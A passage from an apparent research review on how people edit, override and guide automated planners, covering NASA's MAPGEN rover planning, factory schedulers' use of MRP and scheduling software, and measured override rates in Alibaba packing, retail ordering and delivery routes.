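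MAPGEN combined a plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) with an automated planner called EUROPA. On its own, the editor could flag a problem in a plan but not help fix it. EUROPA uses the constraints to calculate the whole range of times at which each activity could start.

Suppose a rover has from 10:00 to 14:00 for 60 minutes of work with its arm, a 90-minute drive, and 20 minutes of photographs after the drive. The program has put the arm work before the drive. The activities take 170 of the 240 minutes, leaving 70 to spare. The arm work can therefore start between 10:00 and 11:10, the drive between 11:00 and 12:10, and the photographs between 12:30 and 13:40.

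The screen shows one version of this plan, in this example with every activity as early as possible. If the operator drags the arm work to 10:40, the program shifts the drive to 11:40 and the photographs to 13:10. It will not let the operator drag the arm work past 11:10. Bresina and colleagues call this a constrained move. In general, the program keeps the new plan as close as it can to the previous one, so it changes the operator's earlier choices only if they violate a constraint.

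The program put the arm work before the drive only to keep the two separate. A constrained move preserves that order, so dragging the arm work later pushes the drive later too. Operators sometimes wanted to reverse such an order, so the developers added a "super-move", which suspends the program's ordering choices until the move is complete.

This arrangement makes edits hard to count. In the example, comparing the plans before and after would show three changed start times, but the operator made one decision and the program worked out its consequences.

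### Planning a few requests at a time

Operators wanted to choose how much of the planning to automate, and the developers gave them three operations. Requests not yet in the plan appeared in a part of the screen called the hopper.

| Operation | What the operator specified | What the program decided |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Which requests to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | Some requests to add to the existing plan | Whether and where they fit |
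| Place selected goals | One activity and an approximate time | The closest time that worked |

Bresina and colleagues report that "plan all" produced plans with nearly the maximum possible number of observations, though they do not explain how they estimated that maximum. Operators still rarely used "plan all". Its plans tended to lack a structure that people could easily follow, so they were hard to explain at the approval meeting. They also did not reflect preferences that nobody had been able to put into the model, such as which cuts would bother the scientists least.

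Operators often used "plan selected goals" instead of "plan all", adding a few requests, checking the result and then adding more. The final plan was similar to the one from "plan all", according to Bresina and colleagues, but operators understood it, could adjust it as it grew, and had a complete plan ready at almost any time. A count of who proposed each start time might barely distinguish the two methods, even though operators understood the plan much better when they built it up gradually.

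Army officers using CADET soon began having it expand a whole plan at once, perhaps because they could check the result against their own sketch. MAPGEN's operator, by contrast, was combining requests from other people and had to justify to them what was left out.

### Refusals without reasons

According to Bresina and colleagues, the clearest lesson from the mission was that operators needed better explanations of the program's behavior, especially of why it could not fit in an activity or why it stopped them from dragging one any further.

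The program could display a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. If a scientist added an 80-minute observation to the invented plan, the nogood would be short, because the four activities would need 250 minutes and only 240 are available. During the mission, a nogood could involve hundreds of constraints, some of which came from the program's own ordering decisions, which the operator had no reason to know about. Operators found nogoods useful when editing constraints, but only the developers used them when building plans, to find bugs.

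Bresina and colleagues were working on a way to merge related constraints, which typically shortened the mission's nogoods (sets of constraints that cannot all be satisfied) to about a tenth of their length. A nogood of 300 constraints would still have 30 entries after merging, so they also proposed summarising the program's ordering decisions and letting the operator expand any part of the summary.

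Operators of other systems also needed to see how a program behaved. Kirkpatrick and colleagues summarise Kramer and Smith's experience with a tool for managing military airlift and in-flight refuelling. Its operators would not trust it with critical work until they had inspected its solutions and tried what-if scenarios.

MAPGEN also limited the guidance people could give. Scientists could require that three images be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not specify that they preferred the widest possible spacing. An operator could approximate this preference by tightening the limits and planning again, but that took too long. Users also wanted to protect part of a plan from the program's changes, but had no direct way to do so.

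### Five years later, with a spreadsheet

Barrett, Bass and colleagues (2009), in *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*, describe how the operations team's work had changed after the rovers had spent five years on Mars. They worked at JPL, which, according to SpaceNews, developed MAPGEN jointly with NASA's Ames Research Center. But none of them wrote the main papers on MAPGEN, so their account is somewhat more independent than that of Bresina and colleagues.

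At first, planning the activities for one sol took up to four hours. By 2009, planning up to three sols often took less than 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues credit much of the time saved to a "skeleton plan", an Excel spreadsheet that shows when the rover will be awake, when it will communicate and roughly how much energy it will use. Staff could often make one in under 15 minutes per sol, but only because months of experience had taught them which features most plans share.

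At face value, these figures imply a 16-fold drop in planning time, from 240 minutes per sol to 15. Adding 15 minutes for the skeleton plan reduces the drop to eightfold. The comparison still exaggerates the saving, because it sets the longest early time, four hours, against a common later time, 45 minutes. The plans had also become simpler. Once the staff stopped living on Mars time, a rover could drive and move its arm only once per shift, even when the shift planned three sols.

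Nobody planned the same sols with and without MAPGEN, so these times do not show how much time the program saved. Neither Bresina and colleagues nor Barrett and colleagues give a figure for additional science. The team kept old plans, and Aghevli and colleagues used some to test a later planner. If the original requests also survived, a researcher could run "plan all" on them and compare the results with the plans approved in the meetings to see how far the operators had departed from the fully automatic plan. This would not measure MAPGEN's total benefit.

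By 2009, the MAPGEN step was usually what Barrett and colleagues called "a simple plan inspection process". Constraint editing and activity planning together took about half an hour. Operators mainly deleted or shortened observations to save energy and moved others earlier to fill the gaps. People had already chosen the observations and drawn up the skeleton plan before opening MAPGEN. A log of the MAPGEN step alone would omit those decisions and show few changes, so it might suggest that people were only approving the machine's plan.

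The constraints also affected which changes people requested. They made small adjustments easy because the program moved everything else to match. Moving an observation to another sol violated the constraints and was difficult enough that people rarely requested it under time pressure, so the small number of large changes does not show that everyone was satisfied with the plan.

After MAPGEN had produced a schedule, staff annotated it by hand in Excel to add commands that the program did not model. As the rovers aged and needed new housekeeping routines, staff added those the same way.

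### Schedules that break the rules

Barrett and colleagues also report that mission staff sometimes formally waive a flight rule, for instance when a rover is already in danger and breaking the rule would reduce the risk. MAPGEN always kept its underlying plan consistent, but users sometimes wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

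Howe and colleagues took a different approach in 2000 with a prototype scheduler for the Air Force Satellite Control Network, whose ground stations communicate with US military satellites. The network receives more requests than it can satisfy. According to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the program finds a good schedule that breaks some constraints, and the user negotiates the conflicts.

In a hypothetical case, three satellite operators each request 30 minutes on the same antenna between 9:00 and 10:00. A program that allows only workable schedules has to drop one request. If the program can show all three, even though they overlap, the human scheduler can call the operators and might learn that each could manage with 20 minutes. All three would then fit, ignoring the time needed to turn the antenna. The program could not have found this solution because its data did not show that the requests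 were flexible.

In Howe and colleagues' system, users worked on a Gantt chart, which shows each task as a bar along a timeline. They could change the schedule, then have the program work out the effects and improve the rest if possible. Howe and colleagues involved a person because a weighted sum of criteria could not easily capture the real objective, and because emergency requests could arrive while the program was still running. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' summary reports no trial of the prototype, so it does not show how people resolved the conflicts or how often they changed the program's schedule.

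The Air Force Satellite Control Network was slow to automate its scheduling. *Strategic Planning of the Air Force Satellite Control Network Using Combinatorial Optimization* (Wishon, 2019), a set of slides from the MITRE Corporation, still described the work as manual. Stottler Henke, the vendor of the scheduling tool *MIDAS*, claims that its product now automates much of the task. The company estimates that about half of the hundreds of daily requests need adjusting to remove conflicts, and says the tool frees human schedulers for the cases that need their expertise. The two accounts could both be true if the automation arrived after 2019 or covered only part of the work at that time.

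### Later missions and the planner as adviser

Human-factors specialists from Ames watched the Mars rover team at work for 90 days, and their findings shaped the software for later missions. Aghevli and colleagues describe the design they were preparing for the Phoenix lander, which reached Mars in 2008, and the Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012. They had concluded that it can be very disconcerting when activities "jump around" on the screen for no apparent reason, even when the program is correcting an error.

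In the new design, users have almost complete control over where activities go. The program lists any violations and tries to explain them, but users may leave them in place. If users select "Fix Violations", the program moves activities to new times and may remove those whose violations it cannot otherwise fix. It marks every activity it has moved, and users can undo its changes. The program may suggest new activities or constraints, but does not add them itself.

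This addresses several of the complaints about MAPGEN, though a user can still leave every repair to the machine.

Phoenix's managers at first left out the automated planner, partly because the budget was tight and partly because they thought it risky. The mission's software eventually included it, largely to check and repair timing. The developers expected Curiosity to use it more, for example to check flight rules and to calculate when the rover should be awake. Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, report that lessons from MAPGEN also influenced M-SLICE, the ground system then planned for Curiosity. Both accounts date from before either spacecraft landed, so they describe what the designers intended, not how operators later used the software.

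More recently, NASA researchers have studied scheduling by astronauts. Zheng (2023) discusses Playbook, a tool for planning and carrying out a crew's schedule on missions where messages to and from Earth are slow. In Zheng's mixed-initiative approach, the computer keeps track of the constraints while the crew member keeps overall control. MAPGEN's operators preferred plans built in small pieces partly because they had to defend the plans to a room of colleagues. An astronaut who changes a schedule without waiting for a reply from Earth may not have to defend it to anyone beforehand, and so may have less reason to avoid a button that plans everything.

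## Field studies of factory schedulers and their software

A production scheduler decides which job each machine in a factory does next and when it starts. Schedulers, like the rover planners, use their software every working day, so researchers can study them on the job rather than in a laboratory. These studies have found that schedulers spend little of their time making schedules, and that they often change or avoid what the software produces. Researchers disagree about whether schedulers do this because they have information the software lacks or because they prefer their own methods.

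### What scheduling software produces

Factory software usually plans in stages, as Azani, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Marrying math and mind*, a review of research on how planners and their software work together. A demand forecast leads to a master production schedule, which sets what the factory will make and when. Material requirements planning (MRP) then calculates the materials needed. Finally, job-shop scheduling sets the order of jobs on the machines.

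MRP relies on planned lead times, the number of days that each order should take. If the planned lead time is five days, the program releases an order to the factory five days before it is due. MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, points out that MRP treats these lead times as fixed and does not determine the sequence of work on the shop floor. A scheduling program, a person or both must do that.

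An invented factory has one press and three jobs for Monday, starting at 8:00. Its program picks the job order with the fewest total hours of lateness.

| Job | Hours on the press | Due time in the software | What only the scheduler knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10:00 | Nothing further |
| B | 3 | 13:00 | The customer never collects before 17:00 |
| C | 4 | 17:00 | The worn press loses precision after 14:00, which would ruin these parts |

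The program schedules the jobs in the order A, B, C, and all of them finish on time. But C would then run from 13:00 to 17:00, mostly after the press has lost its precision. The scheduler wants the order A, C, B, which finishes C at 14:00 and B at 17:00. According to the software's data, B would then be four hours late.

### How schedulers spend their time

In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988), McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott drew on a preliminary field study to argue that scheduling theory often does not apply to real factories. They thought it worked only where conditions are basically static and match the models. MacCarthy similarly argues that in theory the problem is solved once a schedule exists, but in practice somebody must still make sure that the materials, people and machines are in place.

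His review covers field studies by McKay, Wiers, Webster, Harvey and Vernon, among others.

| Researcher | Site and people | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| McKay | A plant that assembles circuit boards | Actual procedures differed from the formal ones, and office politics required more than one schedule |
| Wiers | Four schedulers at a truck manufacturer | They made decisions differently from one another, and some were "nervous" |
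| Webster | One scheduler at a maker of cutting tools, working largely by hand | Much of the work was spotting problems early |
| Harvey | Supervisors at 12 small and medium-sized firms that make goods to order | Informal planning was important in making the formal systems work |
| Vernon | A production manager at a lingerie factory, before and during the introduction of MRP | Much of his time went on gathering information and solving problems |

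Adopting MRP changed who took part in planning at the lingerie factory. The manager and the line supervisors began compiling the schedule together, and the process became more transparent.

MacCarthy also describes a study he did with Jackson and Wilson (2004). They observed and interviewed schedulers in several industries, questioned them afterwards about particular decisions, and had them check the findings. The schedulers spent little time generating schedules, since in most cases a computer system did it for them. They spent their time turning the schedule into production.

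Jackson and colleagues describe some of the schedulers' work as compensation, meaning tasks that make up for a failing elsewhere, such as a shortage of a part that nobody ordered in time. Schedulers relied on personal contacts, with whom they could negotiate and trade favours. They also acted as a hub for information, checking and correcting it before passing it on.

Larco, Fransoo and Wiers (2018), in *Scheduling the scheduling task*, timed the work of seven schedulers over a total of nineteen eight-hour shifts. Something external prompted most of the schedulers' activities, but they also often interrupted themselves. Larco Martinelli, Fransoo and colleagues (2020), in *The scheduler's balancing act of sensing and reacting*, shadowed schedulers at a Fortune 500 company and likewise stress that schedulers have to respond to requests and disruptions from suppliers and customers.

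A log of the scheduling software would miss most of a scheduler's work. If a scheduler learns by telephone that some steel will arrive late and moves one job, the log shows that edit but not the call, the other calls that revealed no problems, or the decision to leave the rest of the schedule alone.

Most of these studies follow a few people at one site, so they are good evidence of what schedulers do but not of how often they do it. Crawford, MacCarthy and Wilson (1999), in *Investigating the Work of Industrial Schedulers through Field Study*, also found that earlier studies did not clearly report or justify their methods. A 1994 survey of smaller British manufacturers, which MacCarthy summarises, suggests that schedule changes were common, since many of the companies frequently had to adjust or override their schedules.

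### Five ways to get a different schedule

The scheduler at the hypothetical press could arrive at the sequence A, C, B in at least five ways. The press would do the same work each time, but the software's records would differ.

| What the scheduler does | Kind of contribution | What the software's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Writes A, C, B in a spreadsheet and gives that to the operators | Origination | A, B, C, as if nobody had changed it |
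| Enters different due times until the program returns A, C, B | Guidance | New due times, then a proposal accepted unchanged |
| Moves C to 10:00, freezes it there and runs the program again | Edit, then guidance | The move and the freeze, but no reason for them |
| Persuades B's customer to agree to a due time of 17:00 | Guidance | A new due time, but not who suggested it |
| Starts from A, B, C and swaps the last two jobs | Edit | The swap, if the scheduler made it on the screen |

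The spreadsheet is the hardest to detect. Harvey's informal planning included work that the company did not officially recognise, and a private spreadsheet would fit that description. The rover team's skeleton plan was also a spreadsheet, but everyone on the team knew about it. If only the scheduler uses the spreadsheet, a researcher studying the factory's official records might conclude that the scheduler simply approved every plan.

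A scheduler who changes the data to get a particular result needs some understanding of the program's formula. Suppose the scheduler gives C a false due time of 14:00. The program still returns A, B, C, because putting C ahead of B finishes C three hours earlier but B four hours later. Making C's due time even earlier doesn't change that difference, so the scheduler also has to change B's due time to 17:00. C's new due time is false and B's is more accurate than the one it replaced, but a reader of the log can't tell which is which.

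Freezing a job keeps the program from moving it, as low-mobility marks do in human-guided search. Companies also freeze whole periods by policy. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, describe a manufacturer whose German plants have a "frozen zone" of three to ten days before production, in which the order of jobs is supposed to stay fixed. When a delivery for a job in this zone is late, planners have to readjust the plan as fast as they can.

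Negotiating changes the scheduling problem. If B's customer agrees to 17:00, no job is late in either the order A, B, C or the order A, C, B, so the program could return either. The scheduler may still need to swap two jobs, but doing so no longer makes any job late. *Production Scheduling Theory*, which draws on consulting experience in Australasia, reports that managers also often negotiate for enough capacity to make scheduling fairly easy.

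The fifth method is the daily routine at the manufacturer Heider and colleagues studied. A simple optimization program proposes the job order for the next day to enter the frozen zone, and planners have to adjust its solutions by hand every day. The acceptance rate at these plants would be close to zero, as it was for the baker who edited every draft.

The records would also mislead anyone using them to judge the scheduler. B is recorded as four hours late if the scheduler uses the spreadsheet, the freeze or the swap, but nothing is recorded as late if the scheduler changes the due times first. A manager who rewards on-time delivery therefore gives schedulers a reason to change the data instead of the schedule. McKay found that performance criteria affected how schedulers behaved, and MacCarthy warns that relying on a few measures can lead to "pathological" behaviour.

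### Whether planners know better than the program

The most direct evidence that planners disregard software comes from Fransoo and Wiers's *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008), which compared planners' decisions with those the system had proposed. The study chose a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately, which should have given planners less reason to depart from its proposals. Even so, the planners "systematically and largely" neglected its recommendations, and did so more when the planning problem was more complex.

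This looks like strong evidence for habit or distrust, because planners did not have the usual excuse of a bad model. But Azani and colleagues report that Fransoo and Wiers mainly blame planning systems for lacking necessary information, particularly for complex tasks. The two positions are compatible if a model can be accurate overall while planners lack the information to see the reasons for a recommendation or how to change it. Fransoo and Wiers suggest that planners with the right feedback could adjust the system's parameters instead of its final answer.

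The effect of complexity also has two possible explanations. A complicated problem gives the model more chances to leave something out, but it also makes a recommendation harder to check, so a planner may fall back on a familiar method. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether planners' changes to complicated plans were more often justified, and not only more frequent.

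MacCarthy argues that it is often unrealistic to predict, when the program runs, exactly which resources will be available at each point. A programmer could add a rule for a worn press, but it would be harder to write one for a machine that only started to sound wrong this morning.

Heider and colleagues found that the program's assumptions hold in most past situations but are sometimes wrong because the company's databases are incomplete. Several planners, asked whether AI threatened their jobs, wrote that people have knowledge the current computer systems cannot use. They had an interest in believing this, but the incomplete databases support their claim.

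Azani and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Yahouni and colleagues, in which an interface with live information on production, disruptions and conflicts significantly improved planners' decisions in uncertain situations. This suggests that part of the difficulty is that planners can't see some of the information they need, not only that the program lacks information they have.

Researchers have written down some of what schedulers know. In the 1960s, Hurst and McNamara reduced a textile mill planner's rules to an equation for choosing machines, although they left out whatever they considered subjective. Dutton and Starbuck captured one scheduler's estimates of running times in two equations. A program can then take over that part of the scheduler's contribution, as the protein-folding program did with the move designed for its users, but the part left to the scheduler is probably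 the hardest to write down.

Zoryk-Schalla, Fransoo and de Kok (2004), as summarised by Azani and colleagues, explain that overconfidence affects planners' decisions when their intuition conflicts with the system's solution. The decisions of the four truck schedulers Wiers studied are weaker evidence for the same view. If schedulers only corrected the software for facts it lacked, those with the same facts should make similar decisions, but these four made different ones. They may, however, have been responsible for different parts of the factory.

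Experiments on forecasting give stronger evidence of distrust. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often choose their own prediction over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is accurate. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that managers react more strongly to errors from AI systems and make larger adjustments when AI performs poorly. Demand planners estimate sales rather than sequence jobs, so schedulers may react somewhat differently.

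A forecasting experiment by Goodwin (2000) comes close to testing for habit. Forecasters made better use of a system's suggestions when they had to state explicitly that they wanted to change a forecast or give a reason for the change. Neither requirement gave them new information about demand. If being asked for a reason is enough to make someone leave a forecast alone, they probably had no strong reason to change it.

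MacCarthy describes education and discipline as crucial for running MRP systems. Heider and colleagues expect that their planners would need extensive further education to use most existing methods for explaining an AI system's output, and the planners are unlikely to have the budget or time for it. Planners who cannot tell why a program chose a schedule cannot easily tell whether it overlooked a problem, such as a worn press, or found something they missed.

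A single scheduler may fit both accounts, moving job C for a good reason and two other jobs out of habit. Asking schedulers to give a reason for each change would help separate the cases, but only if someone later checked whether the reason was true. In the example, the factory could check by running some of C's parts in the afternoon and measuring them.

### When changes make performance worse

Changing the inputs can cause the delays that a planner is trying to avoid. Suppose a workshop finishes 10 orders a day and has 50 in progress, so a new order takes about five days, which is also the planned lead time. After a few orders take six days, the planner raises the planned lead time to seven.

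The program now releases each order seven days before it is due instead of five, so 20 extra orders, two days' worth, reach the workshop at once. The workshop now has 70 orders in progress but still finishes 10 a day, so each order takes seven days. The seven-day figure therefore appears to have been right from the start, and the planner may raise it again after the next small delay. A log would record the new parameters and a series of proposals that the planner accepted unchanged.

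Azani and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Haeussler and colleagues (2021) in which suppliers kept updating their lead times to protect themselves from penalties or late deliveries. These updates set off a chain reaction that ended in overproduction and excess stock. The experiment shows how well-meant guidance can damage a plan, though not how often this happens in factories.

IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes the Swiss defence supplier Oerlikon Contraves, where planners had been rescheduling open orders and updating lead times, yet order fulfilment remained low. Their changes may have caused some of the lateness, but planners also reschedule orders that are running late, so the two occurring together does not show which came first.

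A planner's changes sometimes make little difference. *Production Scheduling Theory* points out that the order of jobs seldom matters when each job takes less time than the planning period. If a factory promises a week's orders for Friday and has the capacity to finish them all by then, it can do them in any order. Overriding the program's order there has no effect, so it is a poor test of whether schedulers know better than the program.

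There is little good evidence on the effect of schedulers' changes, partly because few researchers have looked for it. Azani and colleagues found 34,397 articles related to the design of production planning systems, of which 856 also discussed people's role. After screening these and following citations, they included 24 studies in their review. Researchers have since examined overrides in much larger sets of company records, mostly outside scheduling.

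### Dividing the job between scheduler and program

*A framework for decision support in production scheduling tasks* (1997) proposes dividing scheduling into sub-tasks and assigning each to the person or the program according to their strengths. The right division depends on the type of production unit. An unstable process probably leaves more for a person to decide than a steady one. Wiers (1997), in *Decision support systems for production scheduling tasks*, applied a related method to a large bulk terminal. He analysed the production process and the scheduler's tasks, then redesigned the tasks before designing any software.

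The order in which a designer works matters for workarounds. If the designer starts with an algorithm, the scheduler has to deal with anything it cannot handle. Starting with the scheduler's tasks should reveal that somebody keeps track of a worn press, so the designer can include a place to enter it.

Prenzel and Ringwelski, in *Design of Human-computer Interfaces in Scheduling Applications*, prefer to let the person choose how much to automate for each scheduling problem. In 105 hours of usability testing, they gave 35 people different combinations of support features and found that schedule quality correlated with how many features people had and used. The correlation with use is ambiguous, because more capable participants may also have explored the software more. Rover operators, who could choose between planning everything and planning a few requests, mostly chose to plan a few.

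### Planners and newer AI tools

Heider and colleagues surveyed the manufacturer's full team of 11 German production planners before the company replaced the simple program with a more advanced optimizer. All 11 expected AI to help them, and nine thought it would help with many tasks. But in earlier conversations, planners had said that without explanations they would recheck every solution or ignore it altogether.

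Their answers depended on the task. Without additional information, six of the 11 would not trust a new schedule that repaired the old one after a failed delivery, and eight would not trust one that planned the future job order. All 11 said they would trust the AI to plan the job order if it had done this well in the past and described its solutions and process.

Nine planners preferred no more than a tooltip, a small box that appears beside an item on the screen, to explain how the program had searched. Eight wanted to see why a schedule that violated a constraint might still be worth choosing. In the press example, if the program had data about the press, the explanation might be that B is four hours late because C needs to run in the morning.

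Seven of the 11 schedulers wanted the program to show its three best solutions when several were valid. None asked for a set that varied in how it handled constraints, though three wanted variety in product types. The three highest-scoring solutions may be nearly identical, which is the problem FOX-GA's families of plans were meant to solve.

These opinions come from planners at one company who had not yet used the new program. A researcher would need to record what the planners did with its proposals to learn whether explanations led them to accept more proposals or to correct them better.

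Explanations can also lead people to trust a schedule more than they should. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study with hospital planners, warns that people may trust a system simply because it gives explanations, whatever they contain, and may see an unfair schedule as fairer than it is. Its participants consistently wanted AI as an aid under human oversight, which they considered professionally and ethically necessary, yet one of them spoke of trusting the system unconditionally. If a factory added explanations and its schedulers then overrode the software less often, it would not know whether they had stopped making needless changes or stopped catching real mistakes.

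Some newer tools use machine learning for part of the scheduling, which makes it harder to tell where the program's proposal comes from. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, sort such systems by which component makes the final decision on a schedule's content. Suppose a learned model suggests running jobs A, B and C in that order. If a conventional optimizer can still replace the order, the system is "solver-led". If the optimizer must keep the order but can decide other things, such as start times, the model and the optimizer share authority. If no optimizer decides anything further, the system is "model-led".

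Liu and colleagues treat people's rights, such as who may release a schedule or intervene in it, as a separate matter. They also note that a company's regular use of a system does not prove that schedules go to the factory automatically. At the German manufacturer, for example, the program was in regular use, but planners corrected its output every day.

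## Records of how often workers override machine-made plans

Warehouses, shops and delivery companies use software that issues thousands of small instructions a day, such as which box to use or which customer to visit next, and often records what workers then did. Researchers can use these records to count overrides, cases where a worker does something other than what the software prescribed, across far more decisions than anyone could observe on a factory floor. Published override rates range from about 6% of packages to 75% of delivery routes, but much of that gap comes from what the researchers counted.

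### Packing boxes for Alibaba

In warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, a program specifies the box, its contents and the packing sequence for each order, to waste as little space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box.

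They propose two reasons. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the program doesn't and has a better solution. In a review of research on overrides, *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) points out that this includes cases where nobody could follow the instructions. In a "complexity deviation", the instructions would work, but the worker finds them too awkward or laborious to follow exactly.

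According to Sun and colleagues, overrides lengthen packing time. A simple comparison of packages would exaggerate this effect, because an oddly shaped order takes longer to pack and is more likely to end up in a different box. Their experiment, which randomly assigned orders to the old program or a new one, gives firmer evidence. They trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and the new program prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. Another summary of the paper, by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), gives the sample as 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018.

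Among the packages the model picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. In the other summary, the share fell from 30.1% to 24.5%. If all the time saved came from the 57 switches avoided per 1,000 packages, each avoided switch saved about 79% of the average packing time. That is plausible if the worker had to empty one box and fill another. Workers who would have squeezed everything into the smaller box probably saved some time too.

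The overall gain is smaller than 4.5%. If workers override 5.8% of all packages and 29.5% of the targeted ones, the targeted packages make up at most a fifth of the total, so the time saved across the warehouse is probably around 1%. That is still worthwhile at Alibaba's scale. In *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from Zhang's university, Miller (2020) estimates a potential saving of more than $2.6 million a year and notes that the savings from shorter delays outweigh the cost of extra cardboard.

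### Orders and prices in shops

Many supermarkets use a program that recommends how much of each product to order. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 product-store combinations at five stores of one chain. The managers consistently changed the recommendations, for instance by placing orders earlier. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul report that operational factors missing from the program explained the changes. The evidence is correlational, since nobody assigned managers to follow or ignore the program.

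A log can record a single decision as one override or two. Suppose a program recommends ordering 24 cartons of juice on Saturday, but the manager orders them on Thursday because nobody has time to fill shelves at the weekend. If the program takes the Thursday order into account, it will recommend nothing on Saturday, and the log will show one override followed by one acceptance. Otherwise, the log will show two overrides.

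*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a seminar abstract about a field experiment, describes similar behaviour less favourably. Store managers kept postponing orders that the program recommended and rushing to order when it recommended none, and the abstract suggests behavioural bias as a cause. A log that lists only changed recommendations could miss both habits, because postponing an order doesn't edit the recommendation and an extra order has no recommendation to change.

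In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of a decision tool at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides increased profits on products with growing sales but reduced them on mature and declining products. One likely explanation is that the tool had little sales history for newer products, so the merchants' knowledge was more useful there.

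George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that buyers should choose which products to stock and the program should distribute the stock among the stores. Buyers would create the main part of the plan and might never override anything.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested the effect of overrides at the online fashion retailer Zalando, in an experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries. When managers proposed prices that differed from the algorithm's, the researchers blocked some of the proposals and let others through. To limit the commercial risk, they used only proposals predicted to do worse than other managers' changes. Their results therefore apply to the least promising overrides and may not hold for a typical one.

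### Routes planned and routes driven

Li and Phillips compared planned and actual delivery routes over one year at a large soft drink company in an MIT project titled *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*. The figures below for changed segments (drives from one stop to the next) and extra distance cover only the routes on which drivers changed the order of stops.

| | Mexico | United States | Both |
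|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 | 55,525 |
| Routes with a changed order of stops | 45.8% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| Segments changed on those routes | 61.8% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Extra distance on those routes | 12.1% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Drivers overrode 75.1% of routes, but a route counts as overridden even if the driver only swapped two stops. Drivers changed 55.3% of the segments on those routes, or about 42% of all segments. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite the 75% figure as a share of deliveries, but it is a share of routes. Li and Phillips also excluded depots and months with no recorded changes because they assumed the data had been entered incorrectly. If some of those drivers did follow their plans, the true rate is lower.

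Counting changed segments can also overstate how much a driver decided. On a route with five stops, A to E, the van drives six segments, including those to and from the depot. Swapping B and C changes three of them, half of the total. A driver who drives the whole route backwards changes every segment but adds no distance, at least when distance is measured in straight lines, as Li and Phillips measured it.

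They conclude that the changes added no economic value. The data show that the changes did not shorten the routes, but distance leaves out much of what a driver might be trying to achieve, such as reaching a bar when somebody is there to open the cellar. The analysis is also correlational, and drivers changed the order more often on routes with many customers, where the planned order may also have been hardest to follow.

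The Shanghai couriers that Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul studied seem to have lost far more time by departing from the best route. The data came from Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao, and covered almost 1.5 million deliveries over six months. The researchers computed the order of stops with the shortest travel time for 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops. Couriers went to the next stop in that order 47% of the time, and in the median case the order they chose had a predicted time 54% longer than the optimum.

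However, the 53% of choices that differed is not an override rate, because the researchers computed the optimal routes afterwards and did not know what navigation tools the couriers had or what those tools recommended. A courier who followed an app exactly would count as departing from the plan if the app's route differed from the researchers'.

The 54% is also doubtful because the researchers used the same model to find the best route and to estimate how long the courier's route would take. A solver that minimises predicted time will favour drives that the model wrongly predicts to be quick, so its route looks faster than it would be on the road. Even on the routes the couriers actually took, the median time was 51% longer than the model predicted.

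The study is more convincing about which stops couriers prefer. They tended to choose nearby stops, even when a longer drive first would have shortened the whole route. In the researchers' model, a courier becomes more likely to choose another stop than the optimal one once the optimal stop is about 37% further away in both distance and time. Couriers who had worked at the company longer gave distance less weight.

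### Software that predicts what workers will do

At Alibaba, changing the program reduced overrides by 5.7 percentage points on the packages the change targeted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe a similar result from a field experiment by Kawaguchi (2021) with workers who choose the products for vending machines. The workers often ignored the program's recommendations without getting worse results. When Kawaguchi built the workers' own beliefs into the program, they followed it more often.

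In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran a contest that gave entrants past delivery routes with the order drivers had actually followed, and required them to predict the order for new routes. One entry, described in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), learned how drivers tend to move between zones of a city. It generated an order of zones with the same patterns, then used a conventional route solver to complete the route.

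The contest rewarded similarity to past drivers' routes rather than speed. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) gives an example in which the two conflict. The fastest route takes 172 minutes, the one an Amazon driver took needs 177, and a compromise that resembles the driver's route takes 174.5. According to the paper, the driver may have had good reasons for the extra five minutes, such as a safer or easier route.

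The 174.5-minute route is 2.5 minutes slower than the theoretical best and 2.5 minutes faster than the one the driver would have taken. The company may gain nothing if the driver changes it anyway. The contest compared predictions with past routes, so it could not measure how often drivers would override the new ones.

### What an override rate leaves out

The packing experiment shows that the override rate can fall without workers contributing less. Of every 1,000 targeted packages, workers moved 295 to a larger box under the old program and 238 under the new one, a drop of 19%. But the new program prescribed larger boxes because workers had been choosing them, so their earlier choices now appeared as the program's proposals. The same thing happens when a planner draws on a library of plans that people wrote.

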